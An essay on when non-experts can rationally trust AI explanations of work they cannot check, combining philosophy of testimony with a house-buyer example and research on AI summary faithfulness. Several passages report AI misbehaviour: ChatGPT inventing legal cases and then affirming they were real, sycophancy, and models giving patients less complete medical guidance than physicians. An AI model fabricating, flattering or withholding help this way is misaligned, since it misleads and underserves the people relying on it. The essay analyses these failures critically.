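# When non-experts can rationally trust AI explanations of work they cannot check

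## What a non-expert is asked to believe

Most of what anyone believes about medicine, engineering or mathematics came from somebody who knew more. AI systems now do much of this explaining, and can turn a proof, a clinical study or an engineering report into a page of ordinary prose within seconds. The reader is often a non-expert, someone who cannot evaluate the original directly, and an expert in one field is a non-expert in most others. Whether such a reader can be justified in believing the AI's explanation is partly an old philosophical question about when to believe what one is told, on which there is a large literature. It is also partly a newer empirical question about how closely AI explanations match their sources and how readers interpret them.

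Suppose a seller gives a house buyer a 60-page structural report on a house with cracks around the bay window. The buyer, who knows nothing about foundations, gives the report to an AI and asks whether the house is still moving. The AI answers that the foundation movement "has stopped". People do use AI in this way. Han (2026), in *Consumers use AI in homebuying, agents shift to advisor role*, reported that clients now ask AI about contracts and get repair lists from it, and cited surveys in which 82% used AI for insights about property and 53% would buy a home with no direct human involvement.

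The engineer's report is "the work" here, and the AI's answer is an explanation of it, meaning a text that tells a reader what the work found or why its conclusion holds. A summary is the shortest kind of explanation. Both documents give the buyer testimony, which is something a person learns by being told rather than by seeing it or working it out.

### Three conditions and their arithmetic

The buyer can get a true belief from the report only if the engineer's work is correct, the AI's explanation is faithful to that work, and the buyer understands the explanation as intended. Each of these can fail separately. The engineer may have mounted the crack gauges badly, or taken readings only in months when clay soil is stable. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the work, whether or not the work is correct. If page 41 of the report reads "movement has ceased", the AI's answer that movement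 "has stopped" is faithful. If page 41 reads "no measurable movement over nine months, monitoring to continue", the same answer is unfaithful even if the house never moves again, because it drops the period and the caveat. Researchers have measured this kind of distortion in AI summaries. And the buyer may take "has stopped" to mean "will not start again", which neither the engineer nor the AI wrote.

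These errors also need different remedies. A second engineer could catch a mistake about the foundations, but would catch a bad summary only if they saw the AI's answer. Running the report through another AI might expose the bad summary, but would do little to reveal a problem with the gauges.

Suppose the buyer puts the probability that the engineer is right at 0.95, the probability that the AI's answer is faithful at 0.85, and the probability of having understood it in the intended sense at 0.90. The numbers are only for illustration. If the conditions are independent of each other, the probability that all of them hold is

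0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.73.

So the buyer is relying on a chain that holds less than three times in four, even though the engineer is right 19 times in 20 and no link looks especially weak.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, though. A muddled report could easily trip up the engineer's own reasoning, the AI and the buyer together. Without that assumption it is still possible to set bounds. The probabilities of failure are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10. If the failures never coincide they add up to 0.30, and they cannot add up to more, so the whole chain holds with probability at least

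1 − 0.05 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.70.

At the other extreme, the engineer and the buyer fail only when the AI's answer is also unfaithful. The chain then holds with probability 0.85, the figure for its weakest link. Errors with a common cause move the probability towards 0.85.

The lower bound follows from a general theorem. In a 1975 paper in *Synthese*, Adams and Levine defined a proposition's uncertainty as the probability that it is false, and stated that the uncertainty of a validly deduced conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The buyer's reasoning fits this pattern because a true finding, faithfully reported and rightly understood, gives a true belief. Because this limit grows with each uncertain premise, long chains are a worry even when each link is good. Ten links at 0.97 each, as might happen when one AI summarises another's summary of a literature review, have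 a guaranteed minimum of 0.70, the same as the buyer's three links.

All of this concerns the probability that the chain holds, which is a floor for the probability that the buyer's belief is true. When the chain holds, the belief is true. When a link fails, the belief may be true anyway: the engineer may have misread the gauges on a house that settled decades ago, or the AI may have overstated a cautious finding that another year of readings would have borne out. Write *q* for the probability that the belief is true given that something in the chain has failed. On the independent figures,

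P(belief is true) ≈ 0.73 + 0.27*q*.

This is 0.73 if *q* is zero and about 0.86 if *q* is one half. The buyer will seldom have a good estimate of *q*. It is probably fairly high for a claim like "has stopped", which is true of many old houses with cracks, and close to zero for a claim like "the repair will cost £14,200", which a broken chain would produce correctly only by chance. In either case the extra probability comes from luck. A buyer who found out that the AI had garbled the report would lose the reason for the belief, even if the foundations were not moving.

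### Epistemic dependence

Even when every link holds, the buyer has none of the engineer's evidence. Hardwig (1985) gave the standard account of this position in *Epistemic Dependence*. A person is epistemically dependent when they hold a belief but someone else has the reasons that support it. Suppose A has good evidence for a proposition *p*, and B has none but has good reasons to think that A does. Hardwig asks whether B then has good reasons to believe *p*.

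Hardwig argued that B can rationally believe something on expert A's word even if B has not carried out the inquiry, is not competent to do so and might never become competent, cannot judge the merits of A's evidence, and may not even understand it. His main argument was that people in any complex culture collectively know far more than one person could check, so a rule that only first-hand evidence makes a belief rational would make a very large share of everyone's beliefs irrational. The rule would also have the odd result that people become less rational as their culture learns more.

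Hardwig uses the example of a large research team to argue that experts, like laypeople, rely on evidence they do not have themselves. He took a particle physics paper with 99 authors and asked one of them, William Bugg, how the work was done. Building equipment and improving the Stanford accelerator had taken about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups divided up the analysis, and one of them, which handled about a third of it, spent about 60 person-years on its share. The paper reported 47 events. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the theoretical revisions that the results might call for, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

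Hardwig saw two possibilities when nobody holds all the evidence for a result. Either a person can know the result "vicariously", without possessing the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community knows it and no individual does. He suspected that philosophers would prefer the second option because it keeps the old idea that a knower must have the evidence. The more useful lesson for the house buyer is that the engineer is in a similar position, relying on a soil laboratory, published tables and whoever calibrated the gauges.

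One objection is that a believer like B has no reasons of their own. The buyer's reasons are all about the engineer, such as their training, rather than about the foundation. Hardwig agreed that B's reasons are not evidence for *p*, because the case for *p* gets no stronger when B finds out that A has evidence, and because a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has looked into the matter. But he held that B does have evidence that A has done the inquiry and knows what they are talking about, and that this is a good reason to believe *p*.

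One could reply that Hardwig conceded too much. Learning that a competent engineer reached a conclusion makes it more probable for the buyer, and the arithmetic above treats it that way. Hardwig anticipated this reply in a footnote and defended his usage with a case in which two experts disagree. If B believes *p* only because of A, then B's reasons add nothing to A's side of the dispute. He added that most of his argument holds whatever "evidence" means, provided B's reasons depend on A's. That seems right, and it is the point that matters for AI explanations. If the engineer had no good grounds for the conclusion, the buyer's belief has none either, even if carefully checking the engineer's credentials made it rational.

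### Deferring and thinking for oneself

Hardwig went on to argue that deferring can be more rational than thinking for oneself, and that for a layperson facing real expertise it usually is. He was arguing against an ideal he found in Kant and Descartes, that a rational person always relies on their own judgement. A person can stop depending on some experts by studying hard enough, but someone who tried to do without experts on every subject would end up with crude, untested beliefs and be less rational as a result. Matheson, in *Why Think for Yourself?*, described the same difficulty as a tension between valuing intellectual autonomy and valuing the truth, since for nearly any question, someone else is better placed to find the answer.

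On this view, the house buyer should not spend two evenings reading about clay soils and then overrule the report. The buyer may object that there were no summer readings, or ask whether there were any, and the objection may be decisive, but Hardwig held that only someone with the engineer's training can judge whether it is. He allowed exceptions. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer on finding that the expert is biased, acting in bad faith or covering for colleagues. These personal considerations matter more for laypeople than among peers, who can test the argument directly, so the buyer should care quite a lot that the seller supplied the report. Hardwig also held that laypeople should suspend belief, if possible, when the best experts disagree, and that they cannot rationally defer when they have no way of finding out who the experts are.

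That last limit becomes a problem when an AI joins the chain. Hardwig considered longer chains, in which B relies on C's opinion of A, as when a family doctor recommends a cardiologist. The house buyer, the AI and the engineer form a similar chain, except that Hardwig's C knows enough medicine to vouch for A, while the AI passes on what the engineer wrote. It can do so accurately even if the report is worthless. The buyer therefore needs a reason to trust the engineer and a separate reason to trust the AI, and theories of testimony differ on what the second could be.

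### Believing that and understanding why

Hardwig illustrates an uncomfortable consequence of his own view with a physicist who tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle. Hardwig can check that the physicist's credentials are superb, but he has no idea what a quark is. On his account, he may still have excellent reasons to believe the sentence, which shows how much believing that something is true can differ from understanding why it is true.

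In November 2026 many mathematicians were in a similar position. On the 20th Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers, which he had found by working with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant, software that mechanically checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct and said they looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. The proof came with no readable account. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge first gave the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages, then admitted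 that he had padded it as a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, regard this as a real loss. They argue that proofs have mattered to mathematicians because a proof gives a reason for belief that does not rest on anyone's word, since one can in principle check it alone. For most of the history of mathematics, proving a theorem also meant grasping the ideas that made it true. Their complaint is mainly about what mathematicians have failed to learn, and it gives no particular reason to doubt the theorem.

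The difference also matters in practice to the buyer. Suppose the cracks came from a leaking drain that washed out the soil, and the seller has since repaired the drain. A buyer who understands this can work out that a new leak would be a bad sign and that a dry summer is less of a concern. A buyer who merely believes that the movement has stopped can't work this out. The AI could supply the explanation about the drain, but a buyer who easily sees how a leak can undermine a wall may still have no way to tell whether this leak undermined this wall, and would have to take the AI's word for that too. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "epistemia", taken from earlier work, for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people feel they understand without having done any of the work of justifying their beliefs.

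### An accurate source and a justified hearer

Accuracy is a property of the source, while justification depends on the hearer's evidence, so either can occur without the other. If the AI is right about structural reports 99 times in 100, but the buyer believes it only because its answer is confident and well written, the belief is very probably true. The buyer still has no good reason for it, since the same sentences from a far worse system would have been just as convincing. A buyer with good evidence that the AI is reliable on documents like this one may still get one of its rare mistakes, and would then have a justified but false belief. Hardwig accepted that outcome for human experts too, because even a careful layperson will sometimes meet a convincing fraud, and even the best experts are sometimes wrong.

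A better explanation may not give a non-expert a reason to believe it. *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, a 2022 Cambridge doctoral thesis, argues that even if a doctor explains the reasoning behind a cancer treatment in enough detail to provide strong evidence for it, the patient probably lacks the training to recognise that evidence as strong. The thesis asks how a novice can become justified while remaining a novice, and asks the same about users of AI systems. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should weigh the claims they meet, distinguishes claims open to direct inspection, such as mathematical proofs, where the source should not matter, from testimony, where the source's expertise and incentives matter a great deal. The same document can fall into either category depending on the reader. Another engineer could inspect the reasoning in the structural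 report, but the buyer has to ask who wrote it and who paid for it.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) treats the finishing time that an AI-enabled washing machine predicts as a kind of testimony, and observes that people adjust their trust in machines far more by living with them than by reading technical documentation. After twenty loads, the owner knows how accurate the prediction is. The house buyer, by contrast, asks about one foundation, once, and may wait ten years to learn whether the answer was right. In the meantime, the buyer can rely on the answer, which means acting on the expectation that it will prove correct. On many accounts, trust also involves treating the trusted party as answerable for failing, and it is not obvious that an AI can be answerable in the way that a licensed engineer is.

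Scalable oversight is the same problem for someone who is responsible for an AI and has to supervise it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, in which the systems being supervised "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls the difficulty a potential "dependency trap", because people want AI to extend their abilities where expert human judgement is scarce or unreliable, but they need human judgement to be confident that the AI is still reliable there.

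## What could entitle someone to take an AI's word

The AI has told the house buyer that the movement "has stopped". Philosophers have several theories of when being told something is a good reason to believe it. Some say it depends on what evidence the hearer has about the speaker, while others say the hearer may believe by default. Others say the speaker must take responsibility for the claim, and still others say the words only need to be reliable. Philosophers developed these theories with human speakers in mind, and it is not obvious that an AI counts as a speaker.

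### Whether an AI can testify

The AI's answer is testimony in the broad sense that people learn from being told it, but many philosophers use the word more narrowly. Most definitions require a testifier to intend to communicate, and current AI systems probably have no intentions. Elizabeth Fricker, a leading writer on testimony, concluded in 2025 that AI systems cannot testify. According to DuVall's *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026), Fricker also holds that AI output differs in epistemic kind from a person's word because an AI cannot take responsibility for it. A talk abstract from the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* (2023) calls AI output "fake testimony" that serves its makers' aims by mimicking an act of communication.

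Ori Freiman has proposed a separate category, "AI-testimony", for output that expresses a proposition, that no other human directly helped to produce, and that strikes the hearer much as human testimony would. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition leaves out important cases. A student generates several essays on the Soviet collapse, picks one and submits it, and the professor learns something from it about Soviet media. The essay might not qualify as AI-testimony because a human chose it. The house buyer could easily face a worse version, in which the seller's agent runs the report through an AI five times and forwards the most reassuring answer.

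Bell doubts that new definitions help anyone decide what to believe, and recommends reasoning about an AI as if it were a human testifier unless some difference bears on the question. The method adapts Mary Hesse's account of analogy in science. A conclusion about people carries over to AI if the features of people that support it have counterparts in AI, and if no known difference undermines the connection between those features and the conclusion. To choose between human experts who disagree, for example, one looks at their track records and biases. AI systems have both, and a good record is still a good sign even if the system has no beliefs. But Bell counts sincerity and vulnerability to the consequences of being wrong among the real differences, and some theories of testimony depend on them.

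### Evidence about the speaker

David Hume, in the chapter on miracles in his *Enquiry* (1748), traced our confidence in testimony to our experience of the "usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses" (quoted in DuVall). Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has done the checking this view requires. One person can check only a tiny share of what others have told them, and most of the facts they would check it against also came from other people.

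Fricker defends a more modest version, which requires evidence about this speaker on this occasion, not about human testimony in general. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), she argued that a hearer should always assess whether a speaker is trustworthy, by which she means sincere and competent. A sincere speaker believes what she asserts. A speaker is competent about a claim if, were she to assert it sincerely, it would be true. The hearer judges both by looking for the best explanation of why the speaker said what she did. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, the possible explanations include that she is joking, that she is ill, and that she did see them.

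DuVall argues that a language model fails this test even if it is accurate, because the usual explanations do not fit it. A friend may have a motive to lie, whereas a language model seems to have no reasons for or against lying. But other explanations do seem to fit, at least for summaries. The AI may have written "has stopped" because page 41 reads that way. It may have dropped the nine-month limit to keep the answer short, or filled a gap with what such reports usually conclude. These are rival explanations of an utterance in Fricker's sense, and a buyer who asks for the page number and reads the page can partly decide between them. The buyer has to judge the AI's competence but not its sincerity. The only relevant motives are those of the people who supply the AI, so a buyer using a property website's own assistant should ask what the website earns from a sale.

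Coady's objection is also weaker here than it is for people. Researchers can give an AI thousands of reports and compare each summary with its source, which no one could do for a human witness. But the buyer learns the result from the researchers and needs some reason to believe them. So for a non-expert, the reduction usually ends in human testimony about the AI rather than first-hand observation. That is enough for Fricker's version if the buyer has evidence about the people who ran the tests.

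### Belief by default

Thomas Reid held in his *Inquiry* (1764) that human nature contains two matching tendencies, one to speak the truth and one to believe what others say. The second is strongest in children, and experience later limits it. Coady argued that people could hardly learn a public language if most reports in it were false. Tyler Burge held in *Content Preservation* (1993) that a person may accept a claim that they understand and that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He argued that intelligible speech normally comes from a rational source, and that rational sources are, other things being equal, guides to truth. On any of these views, the buyer can start by believing the speaker without first investigating them.

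DuVall tests the idea on a student who asks ChatGPT which philosopher originated this default view and gets the right answer, Reid. DuVall's intuition is that the student needs more evidence to know this. Jennifer Lackey had earlier devised a case against the default view. A man sees an alien drop a book in a forest. It appears to be a diary in English, and he believes its first sentence, although he has no idea whether such aliens lie, write fiction or use these words as we do. Lackey concluded that his belief is not justified, even though he has no evidence that the diary is unreliable. Someone who first uses a language model with no idea how it works is in a somewhat better position, because they at least know that other people use it.

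The arguments for trusting testimony by default apply to AI to different degrees. Reid's depended on people's natural inclination to tell the truth, while an AI's inclinations come from its training and include some towards answers that people like. Coady's shows at most that human speakers must mostly tell the truth to one another. Burge's fits machines best, because it covers "resources for reason" such as memory as well as rational speakers. But his step from intelligible speech to a rational source was easier when only a person could write a fluent page about foundations, since a language model can write a false page as fluently as a true one.

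An AI also has nothing to lose by misleading someone, whereas a surveyor who misleads a buyer risks a licence and a reputation. Default trust in people could not extend to AI if it were justified by such risks, but neither Reid nor Burge justified it that way, and people sensibly take directions from strangers they will never meet again. Without sanctions, we lose one explanation of why believing people usually works out, but the stranger's case has others, such as ordinary honesty and knowledge of the streets.

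For an AI, the nearest substitute is pressure on its developer, which acts on average performance. A company whose summaries are often wrong will lose customers, but a wrong answer about one bay window will do it no noticeable harm. The same pressure can reward flattery, and Bell mentions the sycophancy of language models as a reason to ask when relying on them is acceptable. A buyer who reasons that a successful company probably sells a decent product may be right, but that buyer is relying on positive evidence of the kind Fricker asks for, not on the default.

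Most buyers will have grounds for doubt anyway. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) recounts the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said they were. Someone who has heard stories like this has a reason not to believe an AI automatically, and needs a further reason to think this system is better on this kind of document. Systems have improved since 2023, so an old failure is weak evidence against a current one, but the buyer has to know that too. In practice, then, an informed adult needs much the same evidence under default entitlement as under reductionism. People who have never heard of the problem still need less under default entitlement, and it is strange that ignorance should give them an advantage. Defenders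 of the view can reply that people should be held responsible for evidence they could easily have had.

### Someone to answer for the claim

Richard Moran argued in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that both approaches miss what is special about being told something. A photograph is evidence whatever anyone meant by it, but a speaker who tells someone that the house is sound gives an assurance by taking responsibility for the claim's truth. On Moran's view, that assurance is the hearer's reason for belief. Edward Hinchman, writing around the same time, described telling as an invitation to trust. If they are right, the AI's answer lacks what makes testimony a distinctive reason for belief, though the buyer could still treat it as evidence, like a photograph.

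In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) use a related argument to reach a stronger conclusion, that a machine cannot assert anything and that its "assertions" give no reason for belief unless one or more people accept responsibility for them. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom in treating an assertion as an act that commits the speaker to defending it with reasons and behaving accordingly. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no thought of grabbing a favourite toy and running, has not really made the claim. Sparrow and Flenady combine this account with the widely held premise that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does.

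A smoke alarm understands fire no better than the two-year-old, yet its noise is an excellent reason to leave the house. Sparrow and Flenady can answer that a manufacturer is responsible for the alarm. But the alarm would be just as good a reason to leave if the manufacturer had gone bankrupt last year. The alarm's reliability seems to be what matters, and the manufacturer's liability is one cause and one sign of that reliability. Lackey raised a similar objection to the assurance view. An eavesdropper on a reliable speaker receives no assurance, yet seems to have as good a reason for belief as the person addressed.

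Responsibility does change the buyer's position in other ways. The engineer who signed the report is responsible for what is on page 41, but probably not for an AI's paraphrase of it. A solicitor who sends the buyer an AI summary under the firm's name takes responsibility for it, and so has a motive to check it. Nobody takes that responsibility when the buyer opens an AI on a phone, so on the assurance view, the buyer should go back to the engineer and ask, "Has it stopped, and would you put that in writing?"

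### Reliable words

Lackey's own account, in *Learning from Words* (2008), is the most favorable to taking an AI's word. Older theories held that testimony passes a belief from speaker to hearer, so nobody could gain knowledge from a speaker who lacked it. Lackey describes a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because the school requires it. The pupils come to know facts that their teacher does not believe. Lackey concludes that hearers learn from speakers' statements rather than their beliefs, and that those statements must be reliable. The AI resembles the teacher fairly closely, since its answer can follow the report without anyone supposing that the AI believes it.

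Lackey requires more than reliability. The hearer must also have positive reasons for accepting the statement, which are missing in the alien diary case, and no undefeated reasons for doubting it. The buyer therefore needs a reliable AI and some evidence that it is reliable. Lackey's view is stricter than Fricker's in one respect, because good evidence of reliability is not enough if the source is in fact unreliable.

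Reliability needs a reference class, however. Suppose an AI correctly states the conclusions of 98% of all the documents people give it, 90% of structural reports, and 70% of scanned structural reports with handwritten gauge readings. All three figures apply to its answer about a report of the last kind. Epistemologists call the problem of choosing the right class the generality problem, and it affects every theory that explains justification by reliability. For the buyer, the narrowest class with good data is usually the one to use, but there may be no data on scanned reports.

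### Trust, reliance and opacity

Annette Baier (1986) distinguished trust, which can be betrayed, from reliance, which can only be disappointed. Kant's neighbours reportedly set their day by his walks, and if he had slept in, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. Katherine Hawley (2014) explained the difference through commitment. To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it. On her account, distrust also presupposes a commitment, so neither attitude suits an AI that has made none, and the buyer simply decides whether to rely on it. Many people would still say that the buyer trusts the AI, and some philosophers use a broader notion of trust, on which a climber can trust a rope.

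Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that the distinction causes trouble. As Hardwig described, scientists cannot check everything their colleagues do, and many philosophers hold that only trust in Baier's demanding sense can make up for this. A scientist has to believe that colleagues followed the accepted procedures and did not invent data. On this view, relying on instruments also involves trusting people. Someone crossing a bridge trusts the engineers, and a biologist who does not understand a microscope trusts those who do.

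Koskinen claims that AI breaks the link between the instrument and a person who understands it. She uses Paul Humphreys's idea of essential epistemic opacity. A process is essentially opaque to someone if, by their nature, they cannot know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. Anyone can come to understand an ordinary opaque instrument by studying it, but the computations inside many AI systems are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. So nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how such a system reaches its results, and scientists who rely on it have no such person to trust. Koskinen was writing mainly about image classifiers and simulations, but her argument applies at least as well to language models.

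Durán and Formanek (2018) argued that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if it has passed verification, robustness checks and comparison with expert knowledge, and has a good history of use. Koskinen accepts this as a description of current practice but thinks it does not solve the problem, because it justifies reliance without addressing responsibility. Part of her concern is that instruments embody value judgements. Summarising "no measurable movement over nine months" as "has stopped" involves a judgement about whether needlessly alarming a buyer is worse than wrongly reassuring one. An engineer who wrote that summary could defend the choice, but if an AI wrote it, there may be nobody who made the choice.

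Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that Koskinen's standard would rule out trusting scientists as well. Human minds are also opaque, and a researcher sorting images may be influenced by features without noticing them. Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's from a scan. She can point to the plaques, describe her training and cite her past accuracy, and nobody demands a full account of what happened in her brain. Developers can sometimes offer similar support for an AI's classifications. Some methods estimate how much each feature of an input contributed to an output, and developers can test these estimates by masking a feature and seeing whether performance drops.

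Peters asks developers for more than accuracy. He wants them to have AI experts validate a system, design it with scientists from the relevant field, monitor and constrain it, and supply explanations of its outputs that are understandable and sufficiently faithful to its processing. If they do all this, scientists can trust the developers, though perhaps less than they trust one another, since Peters thinks trust comes in degrees. He also warns that Koskinen's view would let developers disclaim epistemic responsibility by pointing to the opacity of their products. Koskinen had answered that developers remain morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for building tools they cannot vouch for.

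Peters seems right that full transparency cannot be a condition of trust, since no human meets it. But his alternative gives the house buyer little basis for deciding whether to trust an AI. It suits a laboratory whose developers built and tested a classifier for one job. A general-purpose AI may have been designed without a structural engineer, and the buyer cannot easily find out. Even if the neuroradiologist is as opaque as the AI, she differs from it in knowing that a patient is counting on her, which can be one of her reasons for looking again.

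### Accounts built for AI

Rico Hauswald proposes that an epistemic authority is anything whose outputs or other features indicate the truth of a proposition strongly enough that a person should adopt the attitude they indicate. The definition requires neither beliefs nor intentions, so an AI can qualify. Bell objects that a tree would also qualify, since its rings strongly indicate its age. A defender could accept this, since the buyer wants to know what to believe and it hardly matters whether the source is called an authority. But nobody can question a tree or ask it for a source, and someone who reads tree rings needs to know how they form. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini's 2024 paper, as summarised in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice, holds that AI systems cannot be epistemic experts and have at most a weak authority in certain contexts.

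Andrea Ferrario's theory, as Karnatak and colleagues summarize it, is that a user's confidence in a system's trustworthiness is justified if it comes from a reliable way of assessing systems, one that tends to bring perceived trustworthiness into line with actual trustworthiness. This explains why confidence based on good prose is unjustified even when the system is excellent.

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue that an AI is trustworthy if it has a strong enough disposition to fulfil the obligations that come with its function, roughly as a heart ought to pump blood. This avoids the problem about moral agency, since a heart can have a function without having intentions. But it requires knowing the AI's function. A tool built to summarise engineering reports ought to summarise them faithfully. The function of a general assistant is harder to state, and if companies keep a version because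 users enjoy its answers, one might argue that pleasing users has become part of its function.

Karnatak and colleagues set out the most demanding account. They ask when a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output, and they take accuracy for granted as a precondition. To accuracy they add three conditions:

- *Epistemic humility.* The system communicates the limits of its competence in a form the user can act on, and keeps doing so when the user pushes back.
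- *Epistemic access.* The user can inspect what supports an output, question it and contest it.
- *Resistance to epistemic injustice.* The system treats users and affected communities as people whose knowledge and needs count, and does not discount them for who they are.

Each condition addresses a documented kind of failure. Karnatak and colleagues count two failures of humility in *Mata*, where the AI gave no warning about the cases it had invented and then said they were real when asked. For access, they cite a test of three legal research tools, which hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these responses cited real cases that did not support the claim, which is much harder to spot than an invented case. For injustice, they cite IatroBench, a medical benchmark. On 22 clinical scenarios, five AI models gave more complete guidance when the question appeared to come from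 a physician than when it appeared to come from a patient. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem received a generic referral.

### Whether a highly reliable system needs all three

Karnatak and colleagues call the conditions jointly necessary and hold that more of one cannot make up for too little of another. They argue that a system could meet any two and still have a distinct epistemic defect. This shows that the conditions are different and each worth having, but not that reliance is unwarranted without all of them, because a source can have a defect and still deserve belief.

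Suppose an AI correctly states the findings of 999 in every 1,000 structural reports, and the buyer knows that independent engineers have confirmed this figure. The AI gives one-line answers in the same confident tone, cites no pages and takes no follow-up questions, so it lacks humility and access. It would still be odd for the buyer to refuse to believe it, since a tired human reader might well do worse.

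Humility matters mainly because errors cluster. If a system gets a fraction *e* of all questions wrong, and a certain kind of question makes up a fraction *s* of them, its error rate on that kind can be as high as *e*/*s*, or 1 if *e* is larger than *s*. For example, if 5% of a system's questions are about houses that have previously been underpinned, it could be right 95% of the time overall and wrong about every one of those houses, so warnings about them would be very valuable. A system that is right 99.9% of the time can be wrong about at most one in ten questions of any kind that makes up 1% of the total, though it could still be wrong about every house of some very rare kind. The need for humility shrinks as reliability rises but never quite disappears, so humility is hard to describe as a fixed condition of warrant.

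Access raises a problem specific to non-experts. Karnatak and colleagues want users to be able to determine how strongly the evidence supports a claim, but someone who could do that for a structural report would hardly be a non-expert. Read strictly, the condition would make it wrong for laypeople to rely on an AI about work they cannot evaluate, and the same condition applied to doctors would rule out most of medicine. On a weaker and more plausible reading, the buyer only needs to be able to check whether page 41 contains the sentence the AI attributes to it and to look for some sign that the system is reliable. Karnatak and colleagues cite Edward Craig's idea that others can recognise a good informant by a detectable mark. A well-run test that the buyer knows about would be such a mark, and the buyer would not have to inspect anything.

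The injustice of the same AI giving a patient a worse answer does not make the buyer's belief about the foundations less justified. The patient has a serious complaint, but it is about what the AI withheld, and a generic referral may contain no false statement. Still, the IatroBench result matters when assessing evidence of reliability. If an AI answers laypeople less fully than professionals, a test in which engineers ask the questions may overstate how well it serves a house buyer. The engineer might get "no measurable movement over nine months, continue monitoring" while the buyer gets "has stopped". Someone who saw only the second answer could not tell that the engineer's was different.

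Karnatak and colleagues can reply that context sets the threshold for each condition. The thresholds might be very low for a system with an exceptional and well-documented record. That would preserve the claim that the conditions are necessary, but make it less informative. Their conditions seem most useful as a list of what to ask for when evidence of reliability is missing or too general, as it is for most AI explanations that non-experts now read.

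### Where the accounts agree and where they part

None of these theories justifies believing an AI because it sounds authoritative, at least for someone who has heard that fluent answers can be wrong. Under any of them, the buyer should stop believing "has stopped" on finding that page 41 reads differently. For an informed adult using an ordinary AI, they mostly lead to the same advice, which is to look for evidence of how well this kind of system handles this kind of document, and to go to a responsible person when much depends on the answer.

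The theories disagree when only some of evidence, reliability and responsibility are present. The table applies the four general theories to a buyer who has no specific reason for doubt.

| Case | Reductionism | Default entitlement | Assurance | Lackey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate AI; the buyer knows its test results; nobody answers for it | Justified | Justified | Only as evidence | Justified |
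| An equally accurate AI about which the buyer knows nothing | Not justified | Justified, if the default covers machines | No assurance | Not justified |
| An inaccurate AI; sound-looking test results mislead the buyer | Justified | Justified | Only as evidence | Not justified |
| An inaccurate AI; a respected surveyor signs its answer without checking | Justified | Justified | Disputed | Not justified |

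In the third case, a reductionist can say that the buyer did everything right and was unlucky, while Lackey would say that the words were never good enough to learn from. Both descriptions seem fair. The first is about whether to blame the buyer, and the second is about whether the buyer has gained knowledge.

Of these cases, employers and AI companies are most likely to create the last. The surveyor's signature gives the buyer a person who answers for the claim, which is what Moran and Hinchman ask for. They could reply that an assurance is worth little from someone in no position to give it. Sparrow and Flenady warn that people will end up responsible for claims they never made. A manager who approves an AI's safety analysis without being able to evaluate it is in the surveyor's position. The approval determines who is accountable if the analysis is wrong, but it doesn't make the analysis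 more likely to be right unless the manager can test it somehow.

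## How AI summaries change what the source said

Under nearly every theory of testimony, the house buyer needs to find out how faithfully AI systems report documents. Researchers have measured this mostly in medicine and science. Some of the errors they found were outright inventions, but many were smaller, such as leaving out a "may" or presenting a finding about one group of patients as if it applied to everyone.

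### Five kinds of change

A summary has to leave things out. It becomes unfaithful when it would lead its reader to believe something the source does not support. The table shows five ways this can happen, using made-up lines from the structural report.

| Change | The engineer's report | The AI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Wider scope | The bay window has not moved since March | The house has not moved since March |
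| Raised certainty | A leaking drain may have caused the cracks | A leaking drain caused the cracks |
| Changed framing | Two of the five gauges recorded slight movement | Most gauges recorded no movement |
| Omitted limits | No measurable movement over nine months, monitoring to continue | No measurable movement |
| Invented content | Nothing about insurance | Insurers will treat the movement as historic |

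These kinds of change overlap. For example, "has stopped" both omits a limit and raises the certainty. Teams also define the kinds differently, so readers can't add their percentages and need to know what each team counted to compare them.

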